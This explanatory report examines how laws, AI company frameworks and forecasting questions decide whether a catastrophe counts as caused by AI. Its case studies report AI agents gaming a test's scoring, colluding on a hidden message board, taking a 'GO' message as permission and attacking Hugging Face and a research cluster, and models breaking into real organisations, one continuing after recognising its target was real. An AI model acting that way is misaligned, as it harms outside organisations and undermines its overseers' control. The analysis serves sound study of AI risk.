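In draft guidance published in 2025, the European Commission gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The incident still counts, even though the doctor's decision comes between the error and the injury. Unlike the doctor, the group in the eighteen-month case was not misled. This difference may not matter, because the words "or indirectly" make no exception for people who know what they are doing.

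It is less clear that the AI system had an "incident". If its safeguards should have blocked the request, their failure looks like a malfunction. If it had no safeguards, it worked as its developer built it, and the only thing that went wrong was what the group did with the answer. The case probably counts because "incident" is a broad word, but a developer could dispute that.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report when there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, even if the provider hasn't proved one. This is sensible for a reporting rule, because investigators often can't establish what caused a disaster until long after the first report is due.

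### How AI companies class help to an attacker

Company frameworks measure how much a model could add to an attacker's abilities, so companies can apply them without deciding who caused an attack. The attacker's free choice doesn't reduce what the model adds, which means a framework can treat an indirect contribution as seriously as a direct cause.

How an indirect contribution is classed depends on what the attacker could do without the model. The test in OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is whether a model provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what novices would have with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

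A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons only if it can "significantly" help people with basic technical backgrounds. The company's first policy, in 2023, gave search engines and textbooks as examples of the baseline without AI. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to uplift that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" implies a comparison, and the company's first framework, from 2024, compared a model's help with what attackers could achieve by other means.

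"Meaningful" and "significantly" are no more precise than "materially", so the choice of baseline may matter more than the choice of word. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and a 10% chance with a chatbot from any one of three companies. Each chatbot adds nine percentage points compared with the tools of 2021, but nothing compared with everything else available today, because the group could use one of the other two. With the second baseline, all three companies could report no uplift, although together they had made success ten times as likely.

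A baseline without modern AI avoids this, and SB 53 does something similar by ignoring other foundation models. Rival models can still affect how a company responds to the uplift. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

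In the eighteen-month case, the advice would count as uplift under all three frameworks, at least if the attackers had only modest skill. If they were experts, OpenAI's threshold for helping novices would not apply, and the model would have to meet the higher threshold of enabling experts to develop new threats. The delay between the advice and the attack makes no difference to a company, because it must choose its safeguards before either happens.

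### How forecasting questions decide

A forecasting question needs a rule for deciding later whether the answer was yes or no. In the 2022 tournament, the question about nuclear weapons used a but-for test with a time limit. A catastrophe counted if it would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without the "substantial involvement" of nuclear weapons in the preceding year. As a check, the organisers added that the weapons were not a cause if they could have unexpectedly failed without making the catastrophe dramatically less likely.

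The rule counts some indirect deaths. If the explosions killed fewer than a tenth of humanity but the nuclear winter that followed killed more, the war would qualify. A panel of experts would decide any case on which reasonable people disagreed.

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) applies the same rule to AI instead of nuclear weapons, and uses the same population threshold that the tournament used for extinction. The forecast stood at 2% in October 2025, with 76 forecasters. The tournament's own AI questions presumably worked the same way, since the Forecasting Research Institute is responsible for both sets of questions.

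The eighteen-month case does not meet this rule because the group got its advice six months too early. The organisers' check gives the same result, since the group was no longer using AI a year before the attack and would have carried on if every AI system had failed then. If the group had asked for the advice eleven months before the release, the rule would have attributed the same billion deaths to AI, although they are far too few to count for the question about 5,000 people.

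The one-year limit suits nuclear weapons much better than AI. A nuclear weapon causes harm at the end of a plan, so a year is long enough to connect it with the catastrophe. An AI system may contribute most at the beginning, when attackers choose a design, and building the weapon could then take years. The limit therefore excludes some of the slowest and most careful attackers. It would hardly affect an AI-driven attack, because the AI system is still active at the end.

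It is also unclear when the "event" begins. The advice is too old if the event begins with the release, but it may fall within the year if the event includes building the weapon. The nuclear question has less of this problem, because everyone would know when the first warhead exploded.

Metaculus's series on global catastrophes instead requires the catastrophe to result "principally" from the deployment of AI. This rule has no time limit, but unlike the but-for test, it requires comparing causes. AI, the attackers and the pathogen were all necessary in the eighteen-month case, so someone has to decide which mattered most. Most people would probably choose the attackers or the pathogen, so the case would fit more naturally under the series' question on biotechnology.

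Under the but-for test, a pandemic can count as a catastrophe from AI and also as one from an engineered pathogen, if both were necessary for it to happen. Counting only what "principally" caused a catastrophe reduces this double counting, because a catastrophe can have only one principal cause, or at most two equally important ones. But it can also leave out a contribution without which nobody would have died.

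Some forecasting questions exclude cases in which AI only helped a person. A Manifold prediction market question about an AI disaster costing at least $1 billion requires AI to have been involved in the decisions that led to it. Helping a person develop a weapon would not be enough. Two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions exclude disasters that a human ordered and disasters that resulted from a failure to monitor the system properly. That last condition might exclude the damage done by the runaway agents, even though they caused it directly.

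### One attack under every rule

The table shows how each rule would treat the eighteen-month case.

| Rule | Deciding words or condition | AI's doing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Caused or materially enabled" | Yes | The advice made the weapon possible |
| SB 53, and New York's Act as amended | "Materially contribute" | Yes | AI gave expert-level help with a listed weapon |
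| New York's bill, March 2025 | "Substantially easier or more likely" | Yes | The group could not have managed alone |
| New York's bill as passed in 2025 | "Probable consequence" | Doubtful | The attack was foreseeable but unlikely |
| EU AI Act | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Probably | An indirect link is enough, if the advice was an incident |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Uplift over a baseline | Yes, if the group lacked expertise | Older tools would not have given the same help |
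| Metaculus, population below 5,000 (causal rule only) | But-for test within one year | No | The help came eighteen months earlier |
| Metaculus, global catastrophe | "Principally" | Probably not | The attackers or the pathogen would count as the main cause |
| Manifold, $1 billion disaster | AI involved in the decisions | No | People made all the decisions |

The laws and company frameworks mostly count the attack as an AI catastrophe, but the forecasting questions mostly don't. A company could therefore have to treat it as one under SB 53, while a forecaster who had given such a catastrophe a 1% probability would be scored as if none had happened.

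Small changes to the case would reverse several of these answers. If a public library had held the advice in much the same form, it would not count under either Californian text. If the group had still depended on AI six months before the release, the one-year limit would not exclude the attack. If an AI system had chosen to make the weapon and released it by itself, AI would be responsible under nearly all the rules.

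### The same beliefs can produce different estimates

Attribution rules can change an estimate of AI risk even if nobody disagrees about what will happen. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that an attack involving AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity this century, and expects at most one such attack. The 10% consists of four possibilities:

- a 2% chance of an AI-driven attack
- a 3% chance that people attack with AI help that they needed and received in the final year
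- a 3% chance that people attack with AI help that they needed and received earlier
- a 2% chance that people attack with AI help that they didn't need

The forecaster could then truthfully report any of these figures:

| What counts as caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Any contribution by AI | 10% |
| Any contribution without which the attack would not have happened | 8% |
| The same, but only in the year before the attack | 5% |
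| Only attacks in which AI chose and carried out the main steps | 2% |

The highest figure is five times the lowest, a slightly smaller gap than the one between superforecasters and AI experts on AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament. The written rule can't explain the tournament gap, since both groups answered the same question. But some forecasters may have considered only AI systems that escape human control, while others also included terrorists who use chatbots.

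Prediction markets show a similar effect, though less clearly. On one Manifold market in 2025, the probability that AI would cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030 was 32%, and disasters in which people misused AI counted. Another market required only 100,000 deaths, before 2029, but excluded AI systems that followed an authorised person's orders. Its probability was lower despite the lower death threshold. The attribution rule probably explains part of the difference, but the size of that part is unknown because the first market also had an extra year and could be satisfied by economic damage alone, and few people had traded on some of these questions.

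These distinctions tend to disappear when estimates reach the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm in September 2026 after an AI researcher's resignation post drew wide attention to estimates of 10%, 20% or more for an AI catastrophe. Two such estimates may differ because the people who gave them used different rules for counting indirect contributions or were thinking of different losses, though readers will naturally assume that one person is more worried than the other.

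### Arguments for a wide rule

The main argument for a wide rule is that it includes contributions that someone could have prevented. In the eighteen-month case, a filter that blocked one conversation would have saved a billion lives. If official investigators ruled out AI as a cause because people made the final choice or too much time had passed, they might overlook the easiest place to stop the next attack. There may be thousands of potential attackers unknown to the police, but only a few companies that make the most capable models.

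A rule that required AI to cause harm directly would also be hard to apply to software. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that an algorithm can't take physical action by itself, so some other mechanism must inflict the harm. That mechanism could be the motors that open a dam's floodgates or an operator whom the program misleads. If every intermediate step made a cause indirect, no chatbot could directly kill anyone. This supports asking whether a later choice was free instead of counting steps.

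American negligence law usually requires harm to have been foreseeable. Abungu (2026) also argues that courts should relax this requirement, in favour of the people harmed, when a developer's choices made unexpected results more likely. A developer may say that nobody could have predicted what its model would do, but Abungu holds the developer partly responsible for that unpredictability, because developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making their systems understandable.

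That argument is strongest for AI-driven attacks, where the model itself behaves unexpectedly. It is weaker in the eighteen-month case. A developer that has tested its model for dangerous biological knowledge already knows that someone might misuse the model, but it can't predict which user will, and making the model easier to understand wouldn't change that.

### Arguments for a narrow rule

Critics of a wide rule can reply that it makes every general-purpose technology a cause. The group also needed electricity, and probably computers and the internet, which all pass the but-for test. Yet nobody would call the attack an electricity catastrophe. As more people use AI for ordinary tasks such as translation and email, it will contribute to almost every attack, as it will to almost every business and school.

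A rule that counts any contribution from AI would eventually produce estimates that don't measure how much AI adds to the risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack this century is 5% with or without AI, and every attacker uses AI to translate documents. This rule would put the risk from AI at 5%, although getting rid of AI would not reduce the danger. Governments might then spend money on AI safety that would save more lives if spent on vaccines or disease surveillance.

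It may also be unfair to hold developers responsible for every crime in which their products played some part, and doing so might lead them to refuse to help with legitimate work. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon also helps people develop vaccines, so a model that refused all questions about it would be of little use to medical researchers.

The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because an AI developer can prevent its contribution to an attack much more easily than a power company can. The developer can often refuse a dangerous request while still answering everything else, although its safeguards are imperfect and determined users may get around them. A power company can't cut off murderers without knowing who they are, or supply electricity that works only for harmless purposes.

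New York's abandoned clause recognised this difference in its third condition, which required that the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the attacker's conduct. A law could keep that condition and drop the requirement that the attack be probable. The eighteen-month case would then count if an ordinary filter would have stopped the conversation, but AI's help with a routine email would not. California's SB 53 reaches a similar result more simply. It uses the broad verb "contribute" but covers only a short list of dangerous conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon. A chatbot that corrected the group's grammar may have contributed to the attack, but it didn't give that kind of help.

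The best rule also depends on its purpose. A reporting law can be broad, because an unnecessary report does little harm compared with a missed warning. A court that orders a company to pay damages, or an official who blocks a release, has more reason to require a substantial and preventable contribution. For forecasts, the most useful rule would be a but-for test with no time limit, alongside a separate estimate for AI-driven attacks. The first figure would show how much of the danger depends on AI, and the second how much comes from AI systems acting on their own.

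A future tournament could also measure how attribution rules affect forecasts by asking the same people about the same number of deaths under two different rules. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 debate between worried and sceptical forecasters that compared definitions of a disaster, but not rules for deciding whether AI caused it.

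## What part has AI played in attacks, trials and war games so far?

Since late 2025, AI developers have published detailed accounts of several real computer network break-ins in which their models played a part. There is less evidence on biological weapons and nuclear war, and it comes from trials and simulations. For each case, we can ask who set the aim, who chose the means and who took the last step.

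### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers stole passwords and internal data, but Anthropic mentions no physical damage or deaths.

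Human operators chose the targets. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take.

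Anthropic gives two examples of how Claude and people divided the work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied roughly 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples.

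The operators did little of the work but kept much of the control. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude would have attacked anyone if the operators had not named a target, and they could have stopped each intrusion at several points. GTG-1002 is therefore an AI-assisted attack, though close to an AI-driven one because the AI chose many of the detailed means. If the operators had approved every request without reading it, the attack would have been AI-driven except for its aim.

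Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Several security specialists doubted Anthropic's account of the attack. The company published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, that security companies usually release to help others look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also first said that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. Critics added that the company benefits if people think its product is powerful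 and that defenders need it.

None of this shows that the campaign was invented, and Anthropic, unlike outsiders, could see how the attackers used its model. But the 80–90% figure is one company's estimate, and nobody else has been able to check it. It also doesn't measure how much AI added to what the attackers could already do. GTG-1002 was well funded and relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, so it might have broken into some of the same organisations without AI, though Anthropic doesn't estimate how many.

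### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software inside a closed environment and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

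Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. The research organisation METR, which sent investigators to OpenAI, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

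The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging system, and copied some private test data to a public page. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the scoring program would reject a flag unless they had obtained it by the intended method. OpenAI's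 version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Earlier accounts gave a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for the answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August account still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver. METR's explanation better fits the agents' behaviour in the days before the attack, because many were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Under both explanations, the agents were not trying to harm Hugging Face.

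METR's evidence has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers. METR found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the agents had sometimes misled it. The rest of the attackers ran on an internal research model that METR could not question. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the published findings, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

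### Anthropic's three break-ins

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of those runs. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so there were three victims in all.

Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the tests. The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. When they came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

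In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company previously unknown to Claude, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into its network. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company had nothing to do with the test.

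The models differed most in how they responded to signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, and says the models that kept going assumed the real system was part of the challenge. But its detailed account reports that Opus 4.7 gave this justification in only two of the four runs, and doesn't explain why the model continued in the other two. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

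### Who set the aim?

People had given every one of these agents the task it was working on, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to attack an outside company. Whether people or AI set the aim therefore depends on whether "aim" means the assigned task or the attack.

An agent that receives a large goal has to choose smaller ones along the way. OpenAI's goal was for the agents to solve hacking problems in a closed environment, and the agents chose the smaller goal of breaking into Hugging Face. If only the assigned goal counts as the aim, people set it in almost every case, however far an agent strays from what they had in mind. But counting every smaller goal as an aim would mean that an AI system sets one each time it decides to open a file.

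A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the people who assigned the task would have accepted the smaller goal as part of it. OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness in the software they were testing, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. By this standard, the goal of attacking Hugging Face was the agents' own. OpenAI said they took "dangerous actions that no human directed".

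Anthropic's incidents differ because the instructions were misleading. The company told its models to attack, put no limit on where they could look for the flag, and wrongly assured them that they could not reach any real systems. A model that believed this was pursuing its assigned aim against the wrong target. That excuse was much weaker for Opus 4.7 once it had recognised that its target was real.

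Another difficulty in the Hugging Face attack is that agents gave goals to one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't include this. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission.

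Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% took part. A few refused, writing that the attack was unethical or outside their task. The goal therefore spread among agents that could have rejected it, and no single agent set it for all of them.

People's decisions and oversights still made the attack more likely, though none of them was a choice to attack anyone. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the internal model had rewarded complicated cheating, which became more common during the run. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT service. The agents in the July tests had run without them. Staff had also noticed agents leaving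 messages in late May, but the managers who handled the first security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

| Case | Who set the aim? | Who chose the means? | Who took the last step? | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly AI, with human approval at key points | AI, after people approved | Stolen data from a handful of organisations |
| Hugging Face | Agents, while pursuing a test that people had set | AI | AI | Some private data; credentials; control of servers |
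| Anthropic, first incident | People, but for a fictional target | AI | AI | Credentials; several hundred rows of data |
| Anthropic, second incident | People, but for a fictional target | AI | Other organisations' computers, which installed the package automatically or unawares | 15 systems affected; one company's credentials |
| Anthropic, third incident | People, but for a fictional target | AI | AI | One application compromised |

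AI directly caused the losses in the last four cases. This is true even of the case in which other computers ran the package, because nobody who installed it knew what it contained.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

There is no public record of an AI system helping to carry out a large-scale biological attack, so researchers test whether one could. People would set the aim and release the weapon in such an attack, so the natural thing to measure is how much AI would help them, which is called uplift.

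The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In summer 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. The participants had to complete five tasks that together resembled producing a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received training, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

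Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three tasks that made up the core sequence. The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse, and with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

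The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval extends below 1, so AI may have had no effect or made success less likely. They put the chance of some benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

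The same model's estimate of the uplift for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The uplifts for each task can't simply be multiplied, because someone who is good at one step is likely to be good at the next. If three steps were independent and AI made each 1.42 times as likely to succeed, it would make the whole sequence almost three times as likely to succeed (1.42³ ≈ 2.9).

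AI did seem to help people get further. Those who used it reached more of the intermediate steps and grew cells about six days sooner on average. It was less useful for exact technical details, which the models often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study of work done entirely on computers, found a much larger effect. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, so the beginners were not getting as much from the models as they could.

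The two results are compatible because answering a question about biology is a different skill from keeping cells alive for weeks, which may be the harder obstacle for an attacker. The laboratory trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the materials and equipment and the participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

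The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst risk from the most advanced systems. As of early October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. The 1.42 figure therefore comes from beginners using a past generation of AI, and it provides little evidence about newer models or trained biologists.

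### How AI could contribute to a nuclear decision

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no AI system is known to have contributed to a decision to use one. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence that decision by affecting the warnings and advice leaders receive and the time they have to decide.

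False warnings are an old problem. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 10,000 days. In a million days we would expect one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real.

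Better AI could reduce the number of false alarms and still make war more likely, because officers may come to trust the system more. Suppose it cuts false alarms from 100 to 10 in a million days. If leaders would have acted on 1% of the earlier alarms, we would expect one mistaken launch in that time. If they act on 20% of the new ones, we would expect two. Developers also have to rely on simulations to train such a system, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack.

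AI advice could have a subtler effect. A system that summarises intelligence has to leave some of it out, and one that proposes responses may omit the one that would end the crisis. Leaders would still make the choice, and they would be better informed than if they were acting on a false alarm. The system would be only distantly connected to any war that followed, and it could be very hard to tell afterwards whether its advice had made a difference.

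AI could give leaders more or less time to respond to an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and much less if a submarine launches it from nearby, so leaders may have only minutes to decide. If AI analyses the sensor data in one minute instead of five, they gain four minutes to think. But if each side uses AI to plan and strike faster, the other has less time to find out what is happening. Automated fighting with conventional weapons could also escalate before leaders on either side had decided to escalate it.

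### Payne's war games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

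At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give in, even when losing. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive when it faced defeat by a certain turn.

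The 95% figure is not an estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. All 21 games used the same rules, which listed nuclear strikes among the available moves, and some games added a deadline that rewarded a last-minute gamble. The simulation also included accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen. No real lives were at stake, and the models' training data contains many books and articles on nuclear strategy that focus on escalation.

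The study also had no human players for comparison. People in war games sometimes use nuclear weapons too, so the result doesn't show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on a good deal but differed in many individual decisions, and the differences depended on the model and how the researchers had set it up.

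Payne's games also differ from how governments would probably use AI. In the games, the models set the aim, choose the means and make the final decision, whereas a government would more probably ask a model for advice and leave the decision to a person. Payne does not expect governments to let machines make launch decisions. His results are more useful as a warning about the advice, because a model asked for options late in a losing war might suggest few concessions.

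### Has an AI-enabled attack killed anyone?

People have died in attacks in which AI reportedly played some part. In January 2025 a man set off an explosion in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT questions while planning it. He shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven other people. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role, and OpenAI denied responsibility. In both cases a person chose the goal and carried out the attack, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT affected the outcome.

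The largest reported losses are in war. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, all intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. If the magazines are right, AI contributed to attacks that killed many people, perhaps thousands. Its role was indirect because officers approved the strikes, although 20 seconds is little time for an informed choice. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of those people would have lived if the army had chosen its targets without AI.

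The break-ins of 2025 and 2026 are not known to have killed anyone, but similar attacks on other targets could. In 2024 criminals disabled the computers of a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later found that the resulting delay had contributed to a patient's death. AI is not known to have been involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got deep into its network without orders, but killing thousands of people would require controlling something physical, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, without anyone being able to switch it to manual operation in time.

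This evidence suggests that a biological attack is further away. About 95% of the beginners who had AI failed to complete a simplified exercise with a harmless virus in a laboratory someone else had equipped. Anyone who succeeded would still need to obtain a dangerous pathogen, keep it effective and spread it without being caught.

To help cause a nuclear war, AI would only have to contribute to one wrong decision. It would not have to help anyone build or steal weapons, because the weapons already exist and their crews have practised using them.

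## Can an attack reach existential scale if AI is only a distant link?

When AI is only a distant link, people decide to attack and do most of the work themselves. Whether the attack could cause an existential loss therefore depends on what those people want, how long they can keep attacking, and what happens to the survivors.

### Why human attackers would probably fail

People who wanted to kill everyone would have to keep killing after society had collapsed. Reaching the last isolated survivors would take ships, aircraft, fuel and spare parts. The attackers would also depend on the same farms, refineries and hospitals as their victims, so killing more people would make it harder for them to continue. Like the AI in RAND's study, they would have to keep going without outside support. They would need a stockpile big enough for a worldwide search lasting years, which would be hard to build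 unnoticed.

The attackers are human too, so they will be among the survivors if they protect themselves from their own weapon, and may die before finishing the attack if they don't.

Few people would want to cause human extinction. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2016) says that anyone who does so deliberately must be both suicidal, meaning that they don't value their own survival, and omnicidal, meaning that they want every other human to die. Torres argues that this rules out most states and political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change humanity rather than end it, and even suicide bombers usually die for a group they hope will survive.

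Lone individuals are harder to rule out. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder to do than a group, and a group's members would all have to accept the aim. They identify three ideologies that might persuade a group: that a corrupt world must perish for a better one to replace it, that humans must disappear for the rest of nature to flourish, or that ending human life is the way to end suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the third. They conclude that terrorists could in theory cause existential harm, but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term.

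### Who has wanted everyone dead?

History mostly supports the claim that such people are rare. Even the groups most often cited usually expected somebody to survive.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Its leader wanted to bring about an apocalyptic war but expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes RISE as a Chicago group of the 1970s. The group planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few revolutionaries.

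| Person or group | What they wanted to destroy | Who would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | The existing world, through an apocalyptic war | Its leader, as a new Christ |
| RISE | Almost all of humanity | A small group of revolutionaries |
| Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" | Industrial civilisation | People living without modern technology |
| Pentti Linkola, a Finnish environmental activist | Millions of people | The rest of humanity |
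| Gaia Liberation Front | All of humanity | Nobody |

Only the Gaia Liberation Front clearly wanted everyone dead, and it published a manifesto but has no known attacks.

Some evidence suggests that individual killers have had the same wish. Torres believes that the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, and then killed themselves, would have pressed a button that destroyed the world. This is a guess, but one of them wrote in his journal that no one should survive. Torres contrasts them with Marvin Heemeyer, who demolished buildings in his Colorado town with an armoured bulldozer in 2004. Heemeyer was the only person who died, and some residents thought he had tried not to hurt anyone. Someone with a similar grudge, but against civilisation, might try to wreck it without wanting to kill anyone.

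*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Many dangerous people have only one of these as their ultimate goal. This makes deliberate extinction less likely but is less reassuring about existential losses in the broad sense, because pursuing any of the other three aims could lead to irreversible collapse.

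People could also cause extinction by mistake. If RISE had succeeded, its revolutionaries might have been too few to sustain a population. Torres thinks far more people could cause an existential disaster by accident than would do so on purpose.

Another weakness of the historical record is that people with no means of killing everyone have little reason to plan it. Suppose one person in 10 million wants everyone dead, which would be about 820 people today. Suppose also that a weapon capable of killing everyone is possible, and that one person in a million could make it. If the wish and the ability are independent, the expected number of people with both is 0.0008. If AI raised the share with the ability to one in a thousand, the expected number would be 0.82. The true figure would probably be lower, since someone who hates all of humanity may be less able than most people to finish a long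 technical project, but the rarity of the wish would still protect us much less if the ability became common.

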